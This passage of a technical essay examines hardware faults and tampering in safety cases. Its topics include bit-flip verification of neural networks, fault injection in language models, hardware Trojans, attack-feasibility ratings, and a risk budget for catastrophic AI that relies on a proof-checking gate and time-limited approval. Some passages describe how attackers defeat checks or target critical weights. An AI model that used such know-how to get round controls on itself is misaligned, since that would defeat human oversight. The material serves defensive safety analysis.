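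Duplication can also increase the risk. The hardened OpenSSL routine executes 21 instructions per byte instead of 7, so it probably runs for about three times as long, which gives faults other than skips three times as long to occur. If a share s of faults are skips, and any other fault during the routine does harm, the remaining risk is 3(1 − s) times the original. Hardening therefore lowers the risk only if more than two thirds of faults are skips. If half are, the risk rises by 50%.

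The table shows how each kind of result enters a budget.

| Result | Entry in the budget | What engineers still have to estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Proof that tolerates one skip | Chance of any other fault, or of several skips | How often faults occur and what share are skips |
| Formal analysis of voters | Failure rate of the locations where faults can escape | The failure rate at each location |
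| Reliability proof | Failure probability per run × number of runs | The failure probability of each operation |

A safety argument that uses a reliability proof from Rely must also account for faults in the processor's control logic, because Carbin and colleagues assume that the processor always fetches and decodes instructions correctly. LAPSE covers the control-logic faults that have the effect of skipping instructions, but it doesn't cover wrong arithmetic. Even proving both kinds of result about one program would not cover a fault that sends the processor to the wrong part of the program.

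Extending LAPSE to more faults isn't always practical. Averill and colleagues estimate that allowing any register to take any value could add several hundred cases at every step. They think corrupted memory is more manageable if each fault affects only a limited stretch of it, since a program can keep copies further apart than that. Their model also treats some corrupted instructions as skips, ignoring their side effects, and assumes that the processor's performance features, such as out-of-order execution, cause no faults.

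Permanent defects are a more basic problem. Running a multiplication twice on a defective multiplier may give the same wrong answer both times. Even if the answers differ, LAPSE's duplicated code doesn't compare them, so the second replaces the first. The coded processors used on metros would detect almost all such errors, but they are much slower.

An average failure probability can also be misleading when a few chips cause most of the errors, because a program may fail every time it runs on a defective chip. In the earlier 10,000-hour budget for a data-centre chip, a proof that covered every transient fault would lower the total by only 5%.

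## Do verified properties of neural networks survive flipped bits?

Fault-tolerance proofs for ordinary programs mostly deal with instructions, but a neural network's behaviour depends mainly on its weights, the numbers it learned in training. Its program is short and repetitive. Each layer multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the results, and usually turns negative sums into zero. A neural network verifier takes the exact weights and a region of possible inputs, and tries to prove that the output stays within stated bounds for every input in the region.

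Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Verification of Bit-Flip Attacks against Quantized Neural Networks*, use a network small enough to check by hand. It has two inputs, two hidden values and two outputs, and its answer is whichever output is larger:

h₁ = max(0, −0.7x₁ − 0.3x₂)
h₂ = max(0, 0.3x₁ + 0.7x₂)
y₁ = −h₁
y₂ = 0.857h₁ − 0.143h₂

Suppose both inputs lie between 0.9 and 1.1. Then h₁ is always 0 and h₂ lies between 0.9 and 1.1, so y₁ is 0 and y₂ lies between −0.157 and −0.129. The network therefore gives the first answer for every input in the region.

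The computer stores the weight −0.143 as the 4-bit integer −1, or 1111 in binary, and divides the integer by 7 to recover the weight. If the first bit flips, the integer becomes 0111, which is 7, and the weight becomes 1. Now y₂ lies between 0.9 and 1.1, and the network gives the second answer for every input in the region. The theorem still holds for the original network, but it doesn't cover the altered network that the computer is now running.

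### How far one bit can move a weight

In an 8-bit signed integer, the first bit (the sign bit) is worth −128 and the others are worth 64, 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. The number 85 is 01010101, and flipping its sign bit gives 85 − 128 = −43. Networks that store weights this way usually scale them so that the weight with the largest magnitude in each layer becomes 127 or −127. Flipping the sign bit of any weight in the layer therefore changes it by slightly more than that largest magnitude.

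Bacellar, Chemudupati and colleagues (2026), in *From Arithmetic to Logic*, calculate the average error when each bit flips independently with a small probability p. The expected squared change in an 8-bit weight is about

p × (1² + 2² + 4² + … + 128²) = 21,845p

The sign bit contributes 128², or 75% of the total. Bacellar and colleagues warn that real faults can hit neighbouring bits together, which makes large errors more likely than this formula predicts.

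Floating-point numbers can change far more, because some of their bits store an exponent. Zhang and colleagues give the example of 0.078125, which is 1.25 × 2⁻⁴. In the 32-bit format, flipping the top exponent bit turns it into 1.25 × 2¹²⁴, or about 3 × 10³⁷. In float16, a 16-bit format with a shorter exponent, the same flip gives 5,120.

Pranto, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Hessian-aware Training for Enhancing DNNs Resilience to Parameter Corruptions*, flipped each bit in turn in a network that recognizes handwritten digits and has 21,840 32-bit parameters. In 48% of the parameters, at least one bit reduced the network's accuracy by more than a tenth when flipped. If each of those parameters has only one such bit, about 1.5% of all the bits have this effect. A modified training method reduced the share of parameters with such bits to 39%.

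People often want to verify that a network withstands altered inputs, but training it to do so may make it less tolerant of changes to its weights. Dangarikar and Merkel (2026), in *Understanding Fault Tolerance of Adversarially Robust Pruned Models*, found that a small network trained this way lost accuracy sooner than an ordinary one as they set random weights to zero. They had only five runs of each, and the results varied widely between runs.

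### Proving a property for every possible flip

Zhang and colleagues built BFAVerifier, a tool that tries to prove that a property holds for every network that a few bit flips could produce. It assumes that the flips affect only one parameter, which may be any weight or bias (a constant that a layer adds to a sum). With up to four flips, an 8-bit parameter has 8 + 28 + 56 + 70 = 162 possible wrong values, so a network with 110,000 parameters has nearly 18 million faulty versions.

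BFAVerifier avoids checking bit flips one at a time by replacing a parameter with a range of values. In the small example, a single flip can turn the stored −1 into 7, −5, −3 or −2. If the tool allows any value from −5 to 7, y₂ could be anywhere from −0.79 to 1.1, so this range is too wide to prove that y₂ stays negative. The tool then splits the range and finds that every value from −5 to −1 keeps y₂ negative. The flips to −5, −3 and −2 are therefore safe, and only the flip to 7 is left to examine. Flips in the weights that multiply h₁ are all harmless in this region because h₁ is zero.

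The range analysis uses approximate bounds in larger networks, so it sometimes fails to show that a safe parameter is safe. When the analysis can't show that a parameter is safe, BFAVerifier uses an exact solver, which represents the network as a set of linear equations with some yes-or-no variables. Given enough time, the solver either proves the property or finds a flip and an input that break it.

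Zhang and colleagues tested the method on networks that read digits and networks that advise unmanned aircraft on how to avoid collisions. Every property held before any bits flipped. The figures for the small digit-reading networks come from tests with 8-bit weights, one flip and a single image instead of a region. The other rows combine tests with up to one, two and four flips.

| Networks | Parameters | Tests | Proved | Disproved | Undecided after an hour |
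|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision avoidance | About 13,000 | 165 | 14 | 133 | 18 |
| Small digit readers | 8,000 to 52,000 | 120 | 51 | 69 | 0 |
| Wider digit readers | 110,000 to 130,000 | 720 | 612 | 20 | 88 |

Only 8% of the collision-avoidance tests ended in a proof, although the range analysis cleared 98.0% to 99.9% of the parameters, depending on the property. A single critical bit disproves the claim for the whole network. The wider digit-recognition networks did much better, but size alone doesn't explain the results. Among the small digit networks with five hidden layers, BFAVerifier proved all 20 properties when each layer had 30 neurons and disproved all 20 when each had 50.

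The range analysis took about six minutes per collision-avoidance test and 12 to 34 minutes for the wider digit-recognition networks. Zhang and colleagues also tried it on networks with up to six million parameters, but analyzed only a sample of the parameters.

The tool is far from being able to check current language models. A small one with 3.8 billion parameters is about 29,000 times the size of the largest network in the table. The fastest tests on the wider digit-reading networks took about 6 milliseconds per parameter. At that speed, checking the small language model on one input would take about nine months, and the time per parameter would be much longer in a bigger network. Zhang and colleagues also designed the tool for simpler networks than the transformers used in language models.

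Allowing flips in two parameters at once would mean considering about six billion pairs in a network with 110,000 parameters. Theory suggests that no method will be fast in every case. Zhang and colleagues prove that their problem is NP-complete, so no known algorithm always solves it quickly. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) proves a more discouraging worst-case result for networks that use some uncertain weights in more than one place.

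A proof from BFAVerifier covers every bit flip within the limit, whether accidental or deliberate. Without such a proof, a safety argument must treat the two kinds of fault separately. Rahaman and Bhunia (2026), in *LEAN*, estimate that 1% of the weights in an image classifier account for about a fifth of the damage that sign-bit flips can do. An attacker can target those weights, which a random flip will usually miss.

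### Random faults in language models

For models too large to verify, researchers inject random faults and count wrong answers. In *Not All Errors Are Equal*, Huang, Di and Li (2026) flipped one bit at a time, in either a stored weight or the result of a calculation, in three language models with roughly 4 to 9 billion parameters. They then measured accuracy on 13 sets of questions. Averaged over the three models, a fault lowered accuracy by at most about 4 percentage points on multiple-choice questions and 5 on mathematics and programming, a net loss of about one answer in 20 in the worst case.

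Most of the harm seems to come from a single bit position. On one set of yes-or-no questions, the model Phi scored 84.0% without faults and 62.8% when a flip hit the top exponent bit of a float16 number. A random flip has a 1 in 16 chance of hitting that bit, which by itself would lower the average score by 1.3 points. Huang and colleagues measured the same 1.3-point drop for random flips at the same stage of processing.

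A fault's position in the network mattered less, though faults in the last three or four blocks of layers did slightly more harm because fewer later layers could dampen the error. *On the Resilience of Text-to-Video Diffusion Models to Hardware Faults* (2026) reports that memory faults did similar damage in every block of a video model. Models that use only some of their parameters for each input were more resistant to memory faults, since many flips landed in parameters that weren't in use.

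A fault that crashes the model is easier to deal with than one that silently changes an answer. *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors* (2026) reports the effects of flipping bits inside individual GPU instructions. Flips in the middle bits caused crashes or other detectable errors 17% to 33% of the time, and silent errors about 1% of the time or less.

Models with 8-bit integer weights can tolerate a very large number of random bit flips and still have a few bits that make them collapse when flipped. *Rotated Robustness* (2026) flipped each weight bit in a language model of about 125 million parameters with a probability of 3 in 10,000, which is up to 300,000 flips per trial. The model stayed close to normal in most of the 500 trials but collapsed in 26. The paper examined some of these collapses and found single flips that could cause a collapse on their own. If one flip caused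 each collapse, roughly one random flip in several million makes this model collapse. Flips that change at least one of the model's answers are much more common.

### Faulty chips during training

A defective chip can make errors throughout a training run. In *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025) trained models on machines that a cloud provider had withdrawn because of silent errors. Most errors were small, but the models ended up with different weights than models trained on healthy machines, and some runs had sudden jumps in the training loss.

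Tyagi and colleagues simulated one defective GPU among 16 in 7,664 complete training runs of two small language models. They judged each finished model by its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text. The table gives the results for the smaller model in three number formats.

| Format | Perplexity within 1% of normal | Changed by more than 1% | Training crashed |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP16 | 72% | 11.0% | 16.7% |
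| BF16 | 67% | 6.3% | 26.9% |
| FP8 | 58% | 0.5% | 41.9% |

Training in the 8-bit format crashed most often but almost never finished with a degraded model. Perplexity didn't measurably change when errors occurred in 1% of training steps or fewer, but it did at 5% and above. However, some models with nearly normal perplexity did worse on reading tests, so perplexity alone didn't reveal all the damage.

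Studies disagree about which stage of training is most vulnerable. Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026), in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, used a single GPU and found that serious damage came almost entirely from the backward pass, which calculates how to adjust the weights. Tyagi and colleagues found that errors in the forward pass could do lasting damage, while errors in the final weight adjustments did little harm, partly because training averages them over all the GPUs. Altenbernd and colleagues injected faults far more often than real hardware produces them, and found that repeating the latest training step largely undid the harm.

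The verifier analyses the finished weights, so errors in training don't invalidate a later proof. Only changes after verification can stop the theorem from applying to the running network.

### How often would a proved property be lost?

The rate at which a deployed network loses a proved property through memory errors is

(errors in the stored weights) × (share that go uncorrected and undetected) × (share that are critical)

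A collision-avoidance network with 13,000 8-bit parameters takes up 13 kilobytes. At the earlier figure of 50 FIT per megabyte, its weights would have an error rate of 0.65 FIT on the ground. At an airliner's cruising altitude, where there are about 300 times as many neutrons, the rate would be roughly 200 FIT. BFAVerifier couldn't prove that bit flips were harmless in 0.1% to 2% of the parameters, and the estimate counts every bit in those parameters as critical.

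A language model with 3.8 billion 16-bit weights fills 7.6 of the 80 gigabytes of memory on an H100 GPU. *RangeGuard* (2026) cites Meta's report of 72 interruptions from uncorrectable memory errors during 54 days of training on 16,384 of these GPUs. That is 3,400 failures per billion hours (FIT) per GPU, or about 320 FIT for the part of memory that holds the weights. The hardware detected those errors, but some errors with three or more flipped bits escape detection. These are missing from the reports, so the estimate assumes one undetected error for every 100 detected.

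Huang and colleagues also tested flipping two bits in the same weight, which lowered Phi's average score from 65.5% to 61.9%. About 4% of such errors are therefore critical for a property about a single question. A property covering many questions fails if any one answer changes, so the share of critical errors could approach 100%. No one has proved such a property for a model of this size, so the second column is hypothetical.

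| | Collision-avoidance network | Language model on one GPU |
|---|---|---|
| Memory errors in the weights | 200 FIT | 320 FIT |
| Share uncorrected and undetected | 100% (no error correction) | 1% (assumed) |
| Share that are critical | 0.1% to 2% | 4% to 100% |
| Rate of losing the property | 0.2 to 4 FIT | 0.1 to 3 FIT |

Aviation's limit for a catastrophic failure is 1 FIT, so the collision-avoidance network might pass or fail depending on the property. If only the sign bits in the uncleared parameters are critical, the upper figure falls to 0.5 FIT. Designers could also add error correction for just those parameters, at most about 270 of them. Without error correction, a flipped weight stays wrong until the computer reloads it, so frequent reloading from a protected copy would also help.

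The language model depends much more on error correction. *RangeGuard* cites a Huawei study of 15,000 AI accelerators with an older type of memory. Before correction, the accelerators averaged 35 errors each per month, or one every 21 hours. Meta's GPUs averaged about one uncorrectable error per GPU in 34 years of operation.

Chips still make calculation errors even with good error correction. Data-centre operators have measured silent corruption rates of 290 to 820 FIT per chip, at least 90 times the highest estimate for the language model's memory. BFAVerifier doesn't cover these errors because it assumes the arithmetic is correct.

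Checksums can catch many of the errors caused by flipped bits. To check the product of an input matrix A and a weight matrix W, the computer adds up the rows of A, multiplies the total by W, and compares the result with the sum of the rows of AW. The two should agree apart from rounding. Huang and colleagues estimate that checking only the most sensitive third of the matrix calculations would prevent 80% to 90% of the accuracy loss from the faults they injected. The comparison can't detect a weight that was already wrong in memory, because both calculations use the same W.

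## Can deliberate tampering be given a probability?

A failure rate describes a process that doesn't adapt to the system's defences. Particles don't strike more often where a designer has left out error correction, but an attacker will look for those places.

Suppose the chip in a reactor protection system gives a wrong answer for one input in a billion. If the plant's 100 lifetime demands bring random inputs, the chance that the chip ever receives the bad input is 1 in 10 million. Someone who knows that input and can send it needs only one attempt. A second channel may not stop such an attacker. If the two channels have separate sensors and different bad inputs, they would fail together by chance on one demand in 10¹⁸, but an attacker who controls both sensors can supply both inputs at once. Thomas (2015), in *Cybersecurity in the Safety Life-cycle*, argues that analysts can't treat unlikely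 events as independent or random once an attack is credible, because the attacker might be able to create any combination of them.

Detection figures have the same weakness. In the railway example with A = 97, random errors seldom get past the check, but someone who can write to the computer's memory can get past it by adding 97 to a coded result. Diagnostics that catch 99% of random faults give little protection against someone who chooses a fault from the other 1%. Breier and Hou (2026), in *Automotive Hardware Attacks*, report that researchers have successfully attacked microcontrollers certified to the strictest automotive safety level, even though these contain paired processors that check each other.

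### Where someone can alter a chip

Rekhi, Amberiadis and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Collusion Threats in the Semiconductor Supply Chain*, divide a chip's life into eight stages, from concept to end of life. They examine hardware Trojans, which are hidden circuits that make a chip misbehave or leak secrets. Attackers can add these during design, during manufacture, or in between, when engineers combine their own circuits with purchased ones. A dishonest designer is the most dangerous attacker, because someone who knows the chip's internals can choose a trigger that almost never occurs in testing. A dishonest manufacturer has to add circuitry to a finished layout, which is easier to detect.

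Changes to firmware, the software stored in a device, are more likely during programming, repair and refurbishment. *Out-of-Band Power Side-Channel Detection for Semiconductor Supply Chain Integrity at Scale* (2026) notes that legitimate reprogramming at these stages can hide such changes. Once the device is in use, an attacker with physical access may read its memory through a debugging port the maker left open, or disrupt the chip's operation so that it skips a security check. The cheapest equipment for causing such disruptions costs tens of dollars, according to Breier and Hou. Software can sometimes cause faults without physical access, though researchers have mostly shown this on chips other than car microcontrollers.

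Rekhi and colleagues rate the threat from groups of conspirators on a scale from 0 to 10. A designer, an integrator and a manufacturer working together score 10. The score is 8 without the manufacturer and 6 without the designer. These scores are only relative, so they can help a company decide which stage to secure first, but they can't be used as probabilities in the union bound.

### Counting intrusions as faults

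A fault-tolerance proof usually doesn't depend on why a computer is faulty. If 3k + 1 computers can tolerate k that behave arbitrarily, they can also tolerate k that an attacker controls. A proof that a program tolerates one skipped instruction holds whether radiation or a person caused the skip. Powell describes two projects that used this idea, Delta-4 in the 1980s and MAFTIA in the early 2000s. MAFTIA allowed ordinary computers to behave arbitrarily after an intrusion, but relied on a small tamperproof component assumed to fail only by crashing.

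Assumption coverage is hard to estimate. Suppose a system of four computers can tolerate one intrusion, and each computer has a 1% chance of being compromised in a given year. If intrusions were independent, the chance of two or more would be about 0.06%. But if one method of attack works on all four, the chance is 1%, about 17 times as high. The 1% is also a guess. Using different processors and software forces the attacker to find several methods, but it doesn't show how likely the attacker is to succeed.

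### Rating the effort an attack needs

Security rules for aircraft and cars mostly avoid probabilities. EASA's *AMC-20 Amendment 18* (2020) asks aircraft makers to judge a security risk by combining the severity of the result with the difficulty of the attack. CANSO's *Cybersecurity Risk Assessment Guide* (2023), written for air traffic control organisations, notes that some industries are replacing likelihood with threat assessment.

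The automotive security standard ISO/SAE 21434 gives three example methods for rating how feasible an attack is. The most detailed one adds up points for the time, expertise, inside knowledge, access and equipment the attacker needs. A total of 13 or less means high feasibility, 14 to 19 medium, 20 to 24 low, and 25 or more very low. Breier and Hou applied this method to an attack that uses an electromagnetic pulse to defeat the check on a car computer's start-up software.

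| Attacker | Time | Expertise | Access | Equipment | Total | Feasibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First to develop the attack, on a spare unit | 17 | 6 | 0 | 4 | 27 | Very low |
| Follower with a spare unit | 1 | 6 | 0 | 4 | 11 | High |
| Follower in a repair workshop | 1 | 6 | 4 | 4 | 15 | Medium |
| Follower who must remove and refit the unit unnoticed | 1 | 6 | 10 | 4 | 21 | Low |

The chip is the same in every row, and inside knowledge scores zero throughout. Most of the change comes from whether someone has already published the attack, so a new publication can suddenly make a rating wrong. The standard's other two methods distinguish too little between attacks, because they rate every attack that needs physical access as very low. They give an open debugging port that exposes a key shared by a whole fleet the same rating as a key inside a tested security chip.

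Breier and Hou propose rating each attack by how hard it would be for someone repeating it, and giving a chip no credit for resistance until there is evidence of it. They require test results if a serious attack could spread to other vehicles or defeat a check on which other protections depend. These rules would make the ratings more consistent, but they still couldn't be added to failure rates. The ratings measure how hard an attack is, not how many people want to attempt it, so nobody can convert a rating of "low" into a probability such as 10⁻⁵.

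### Using past cases or expert estimates

If a maker has sold 300 million chips without a known case of tampering, the usual statistical rule gives 95% confidence that fewer than one in 100 million has been altered. But relying on past use assumes that the future will resemble the past and that someone has noticed every failure, and attackers can break both assumptions. A chip that nobody had a reason to alter last year may become a target when a more valuable system starts using it. BSI's *Integrating Functional Safety and Cybersecurity* (2025), a guide from the British standards body, warns that attackers may stay hidden and strike when they can do the most damage.

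Expert estimates can also be wrong because an attacker who has seen them may respond to them. *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (Brown and Cox, 2011) gives an example in which experts rank five possible attacks from most to least likely. The attacker sees the ranking, avoids the top two because the defender may be ready for them, avoids the bottom two because they may not work, and carries out the third. The two attacks ranked most likely therefore have no chance of happening. A different attacker might always try whatever the experts consider most likely to succeed. The experts' top choice would then always be right, even if they had ranked the attacks at random.

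### Modelling the attacker's choice

Game-theoretic models replace a fixed probability of attack with a description of what the attacker wants and can find out. In another example from Brown and Cox, an attacker chooses between plan A, which has a 30% chance of working, and plan B, which has a 60% chance. The attacker may be able to do some research first. A successful attack would kill a million people. The defender can cut the deaths to 100,000 for one plan, or to 200,000 for both. The table gives the expected deaths for two defences.

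| What the attacker can find out first | Chance of choosing A | Chance of choosing B | Deaths if the defender concentrates on B | Deaths if the defender covers both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing useful | 0% | 100% | 60,000 | 120,000 |
| Whether B will work | 40% | 60% | 180,000 | 144,000 |
| Whether each plan will work | 30% | 42% | 342,000 | 144,000 |

In the last row, the attacker chooses A if both plans would work and gives up if neither would. The defender doesn't know which row applies, so the chance of plan A could be 0%, 30% or 40%. Brown and Cox recommend choosing the defence with the smallest worst-case loss, which here means covering both plans.

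A company could use the same reasoning to divide a security budget between a chip factory and a delivery route. The method does not require a single probability of attack, but the quality of the decision depends on how well the company has identified possible attackers. Such models can also include deterrence. Publishing credible evidence of strong defences may persuade an attacker to give up, but it will not change the rate of particle strikes.

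### Inspecting a sample

Sampling seems more promising because it relies on examining the chips themselves. If 1% of a very large batch has been altered, the chance that n randomly chosen chips are all genuine is 0.99ⁿ. This falls below 5% when n reaches 299, so inspectors who examine 299 chips have at least a 95% chance of finding an altered one. For a batch of 10,000, they need to examine slightly fewer, because each genuine chip they remove raises the proportion of altered chips in the rest.

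| Altered chips in a batch of 10,000 | Chips to examine for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 29 |
| 100 | 294 |
| 10 | 2,588 |
| 1 | 9,500 |

An attacker who wants to sabotage one particular machine may need to alter only one chip. Examining 294 of the 10,000 chips would give a 3% chance of finding it. A 95% chance would require examining 9,500, leaving only 500 to use if the examination destroys the chips. The attacker could also avoid the inspection by altering the chip afterwards, on its way to the customer.

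These figures assume that inspectors recognise every altered chip they examine. If they recognise only one in ten, finding tampering in 1% of a large batch requires examining about 3,000 chips instead of 299. *Reference-Free EM Validation Flow for Detecting Triggered Hardware Trojans* (2026) notes that inspectors often have no trusted chip or design for comparison. This matters most for a Trojan in the original design. Every chip contains it, so inspectors would need to examine only one if they could recognise the Trojan.

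Random selection can still produce a defensible number in one situation. A buyer draws one chip from the 10,000 at random for a controller and 299 others for inspection, after the attacker has lost access to the batch. If the attacker has altered a share f of the chips, the chance that the controller gets an altered one and the inspectors find nothing is about

f × (1 − f)²⁹⁹

Altering more chips makes it more likely that one reaches the controller, but also more likely that the inspectors find one. The attacker does best with f at about 1/300, or 33 chips, and even then succeeds only about once in 800 attempts. This limit holds whatever the attacker wants or knows, because the probability comes from the buyer's random draw. But the limit falls only in inverse proportion to the number of chips inspected, so a limit of one in a million would take about 370,000 inspections, again assuming that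 inspectors recognise every altered chip.

### Leaving tampering out of the sum

Most of these methods don't give a probability, so engineers often make the absence of tampering a condition of the whole argument, as seL4's developers do. A total of 10⁻⁵ based on failure data would be much less informative if it also included a guess about the chance of tampering. Users can also see from the stated condition what they have to protect.

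The objection is that readers may remember the total and forget the condition. By the union bound,

P(unsafe) ≤ 10⁻⁵ + P(tampering)

and leaving out the last term has the same effect as setting it to zero. If an assessor can't rule out a 1% chance of harmful tampering, the real limit is about a thousand times higher than the published one. I​t is therefore better to publish the inequality with the unknown term still in it. Readers can then see that a total below 2 × 10⁻⁵ requires them to believe that tampering has a probability below 1 in 100,000.

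Someone also needs to support the condition that nobody has tampered with the chip with evidence. BSI warns that safety and security teams each tend to assume the other's measures are perfect, and that safety experts may approve a system without consulting a security expert. The safety case could then include the condition without anyone having checked it.

Joint safety and security cases are meant to prevent this. Bloomfield, Netkachova and Stroud (2013) examined how security problems affect existing safety cases, citing a growing view that "if it's not secure, it's not safe". Johnson and Kelly (2019) proposed a framework in which safety and security teams work fairly independently but exchange information at set points. Safety Critical Systems Club's *Security Informed Safety* (2025) uses that framework to show how to structure a combined argument. *Not All Anquan Is the Same* (2026), a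 paper about the Chinese word for both safety and security, supports distinguishing the two ideas, since a security problem can defeat a safety argument without being the same thing as a safety problem.

For a steering controller, the safety case might assume that the chips are genuine and the debugging port is locked. The security case would support that assumption with purchase records, inspections and attempts to defeat the lock. If someone published a new attack on that type of chip, the security team would have to tell the safety team that the assumption might no longer hold. Breier and Hou would then reopen the assessment, and EASA expects aircraft makers to assess new threats after an aircraft enters service.

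Practical experience with such cases is limited. *Managing tensions between security, safety and human factors requirements analyses* (2025), a UK government advisory, reports that engineers had no worked examples of integrating safety and human-factors work with its secure-design approach. The Safety Critical Systems Club's *Security Informed Safety Working Group* is still preparing guidance on evaluating risks that involve both safety and security. *Bridging safety and security in complex systems* (2026) presents software that generates attack-fault trees, which show attacks and faults in one diagram. Such a tree can show that an attack bypasses a backup meant for random faults. But if the fault branches have failure rates and the attack branches have effort ratings, engineers can't add the two kinds of values at an OR gate.

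## Could a numerical hardware risk budget be justified for an AI system whose failure would be catastrophic?

Some AI researchers want developers to show with numbers that a powerful AI system is safe before anyone uses it. One way would be a residual-trust budget, which lists the ways a guarantee could fail, gives each an upper bound on its probability, and keeps the total below a target. Engineers already do something similar for the hardware of aircraft and trains. But a large AI system may run on a million chips, and its worst failure could be far worse than a plane or train crash.

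### Who is asking for numbers

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) contains the most detailed proposal. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect the world, and a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces either a proof that the AI meets the specification or an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't. Dalrymple and colleagues want the specification to reflect how much risk society will accept, ideally after collective deliberation, but they don't propose a number.

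On hardware, they warn that attackers have already broken into formally verified systems by exploiting the physical properties of the machines. The remedy they suggest comes from *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023), which proposes hardware that won't run any program without a proof of compliance. Every part, from sensors and memory to processors, would have its own proof based on physics. Engineers would first have to limit the error from treating a physical device as a computation, which the paper lists as an unsolved challenge. A failure rate is one way to express such a limit, but the paper doesn't set a target for it either.

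Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and a co-author of the 2024 proposal, suggests a target. In the interview *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don’t understand the risks* (2025), Russell puts the acceptable chance of a nuclear meltdown at one in ten million per year. The acceptable chance of human extinction would then be between one in 100 million and one in a billion. Russell concludes that today's AI systems are "100,000 to a million times too dangerous to allow". The article also gives three technology executives' estimates of the chance that AI causes a catastrophe, which range from 10% to 25%. Russell's ratio is consistent with the 10% estimate if that risk is spread over a century, which is about 0.1% a year.

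The gap between these targets and estimates became a public issue in 2026. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that researchers put the odds of an AI catastrophe at 10%, 20% or sometimes far higher. NDTV reports that Russell asked governments at an AI summit in India to set an acceptable level of risk for each type of consequence. Max Tegmark wants companies to calculate a "Compton constant", the probability that they will lose control of a superintelligent system. PC Gamer reports that he calculated it at 90%.

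AI companies mostly work without numerical risk budgets. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) contrasts them with the British nuclear industry, which treats a risk of death above 10⁻⁴ per plant-year as unacceptable and one below 10⁻⁶ as broadly acceptable. AI developers instead use capability thresholds, which trigger precautions when a model can do something dangerous. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) points out that phrases such as "meaningful uplift" in making biological weapons are too vague to enforce consistently. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave OpenAI's framework a score of 0% on whether it states a fully quantitative risk tolerance.

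According to GovAI's *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI*, a limit on risk is more principled than a limit on capability but harder to use. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) proposes Bayesian networks, diagrams that link the probabilities of related events, as a method for applying risk limits. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) overstates what aviation does when it takes the industry's 10⁻⁹ figure as evidence that regulators can set verifiable numerical limits for very complex systems. Aviation regulators verify that figure only for random hardware faults, and for software they require a list of activities instead. An AI regulator that copied this approach would have a numerical limit only for the chips, not for the model.

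### The arithmetic of a million chips

A million chips running for a year accumulate 8.76 billion chip-hours. At a fault rate of 10⁻⁹ per chip-hour, they would have about nine faults a year. If every fault caused a catastrophe, keeping the annual risk below one in a million would require a fault rate of about 10⁻¹⁶ per chip-hour.

| Acceptable chance of catastrophe per year | Where the figure comes from | Highest fault rate per chip-hour |
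|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁴ | British nuclear limit for an unacceptable risk of death | 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| 10⁻⁶ | British nuclear limit for a broadly acceptable one | 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁶ |
| 10⁻⁸ | Russell's more lenient figure for extinction | 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁸ |
| 10⁻⁹ | Russell's stricter figure for extinction | 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁹ |

An annual risk target of one in a million may be too lenient for an AI system. If the catastrophe killed all eight billion people, that target would allow 8,000 expected deaths a year, compared with eight at Russell's stricter figure. The calculations below use one in a million anyway, because even that target is hard to meet.

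Real chips have far higher error rates than any of these. At the 510 FIT that ByteDance's engineers observed during AI training, a million chips would have about 4,500 incidents of silent data corruption a year, or 12 a day. To meet the target, no more than one incident in 4.5 billion could be catastrophic. Most silent errors in a language model change nothing important, but fault-injection experiments can't show that so few are catastrophic, because showing it with 95% confidence would take about 13 billion injected faults without a catastrophic result.

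Checking the results of calculations reduces the risk of catastrophic failure if a detected error leads to a safe stop. The table assumes that every undetected error is catastrophic.

| Share of silent errors that the check misses | Expected catastrophes per year |
|---|---|
| All (no check) | 4,500 |
| 1 in 100 | 45 |
| 1 in a million | 0.0045 |
| 1 in 10¹⁴, the theoretical figure for the metro code | 4.5 × 10⁻¹¹ |

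Only the metro code meets the target, and applying it to every calculation in a large neural network would be extremely slow. Designers can avoid this by checking the actions the AI proposes instead of the calculations behind them. Tegmark and Omohundro suggest requiring the AI to supply a proof that each proposed action is safe. Separate, trusted hardware would check the proof and block the action if the proof failed.

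Suppose this hardware, the gate, consists of 1,000 coded processors. A faulty chip among the other million can produce a bad plan or a bad proof, but the gate will reject an invalid proof whatever caused it. The budget for random faults can therefore exclude the million chips. The gate's processors run for a combined 8.76 million hours a year and would have about 4.5 silent errors in that time at the ByteDance rate. Their check can miss one error in 4.5 million and still meet the target, which the metro code does by a wide margin.

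Stopping must also be safe. If every silent error on the million chips halted the whole system, it would stop about every two hours. Errors in the gate would cause only four or five stops a year, but even one could be dangerous if the AI were balancing a power grid. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car, where nobody can just switch off the controller on the road. They recommend a trustworthy backup that brings the system to a safe state. The backup needs its own proof, hardware and entry in the risk budget.

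They also suggest approving the AI for a limited period, after which it must pass verification again or shut down. Approving it for a day instead of a year reduces the risk from random faults to 1/365 as much. A wrong specification may do harm on the first day, so the shorter period doesn't lower the bound on that risk.

### A budget for the gated system

In the budget below, the gate works as described and the target is one in a million per year. The lines bound the chance of a catastrophe by assuming that any flaw or undetected error causes one. The values are illustrative, and several are generous.

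| How the guarantee could fail | Source of the figure | Bound for one year | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The specification or world model is wrong | Assumed to be 100 times Rushby's figure for a small component | 10⁻² | Judged |
| The proof doesn't match the running program, or the checker accepts a false theorem | Rushby's figures of 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻⁵ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ | Judged |
| The gate's processors share an unknown design error | 90% belief that there is none, and a billion hours of relevant service without failure | 3.6 × 10⁻⁴ | Argued |
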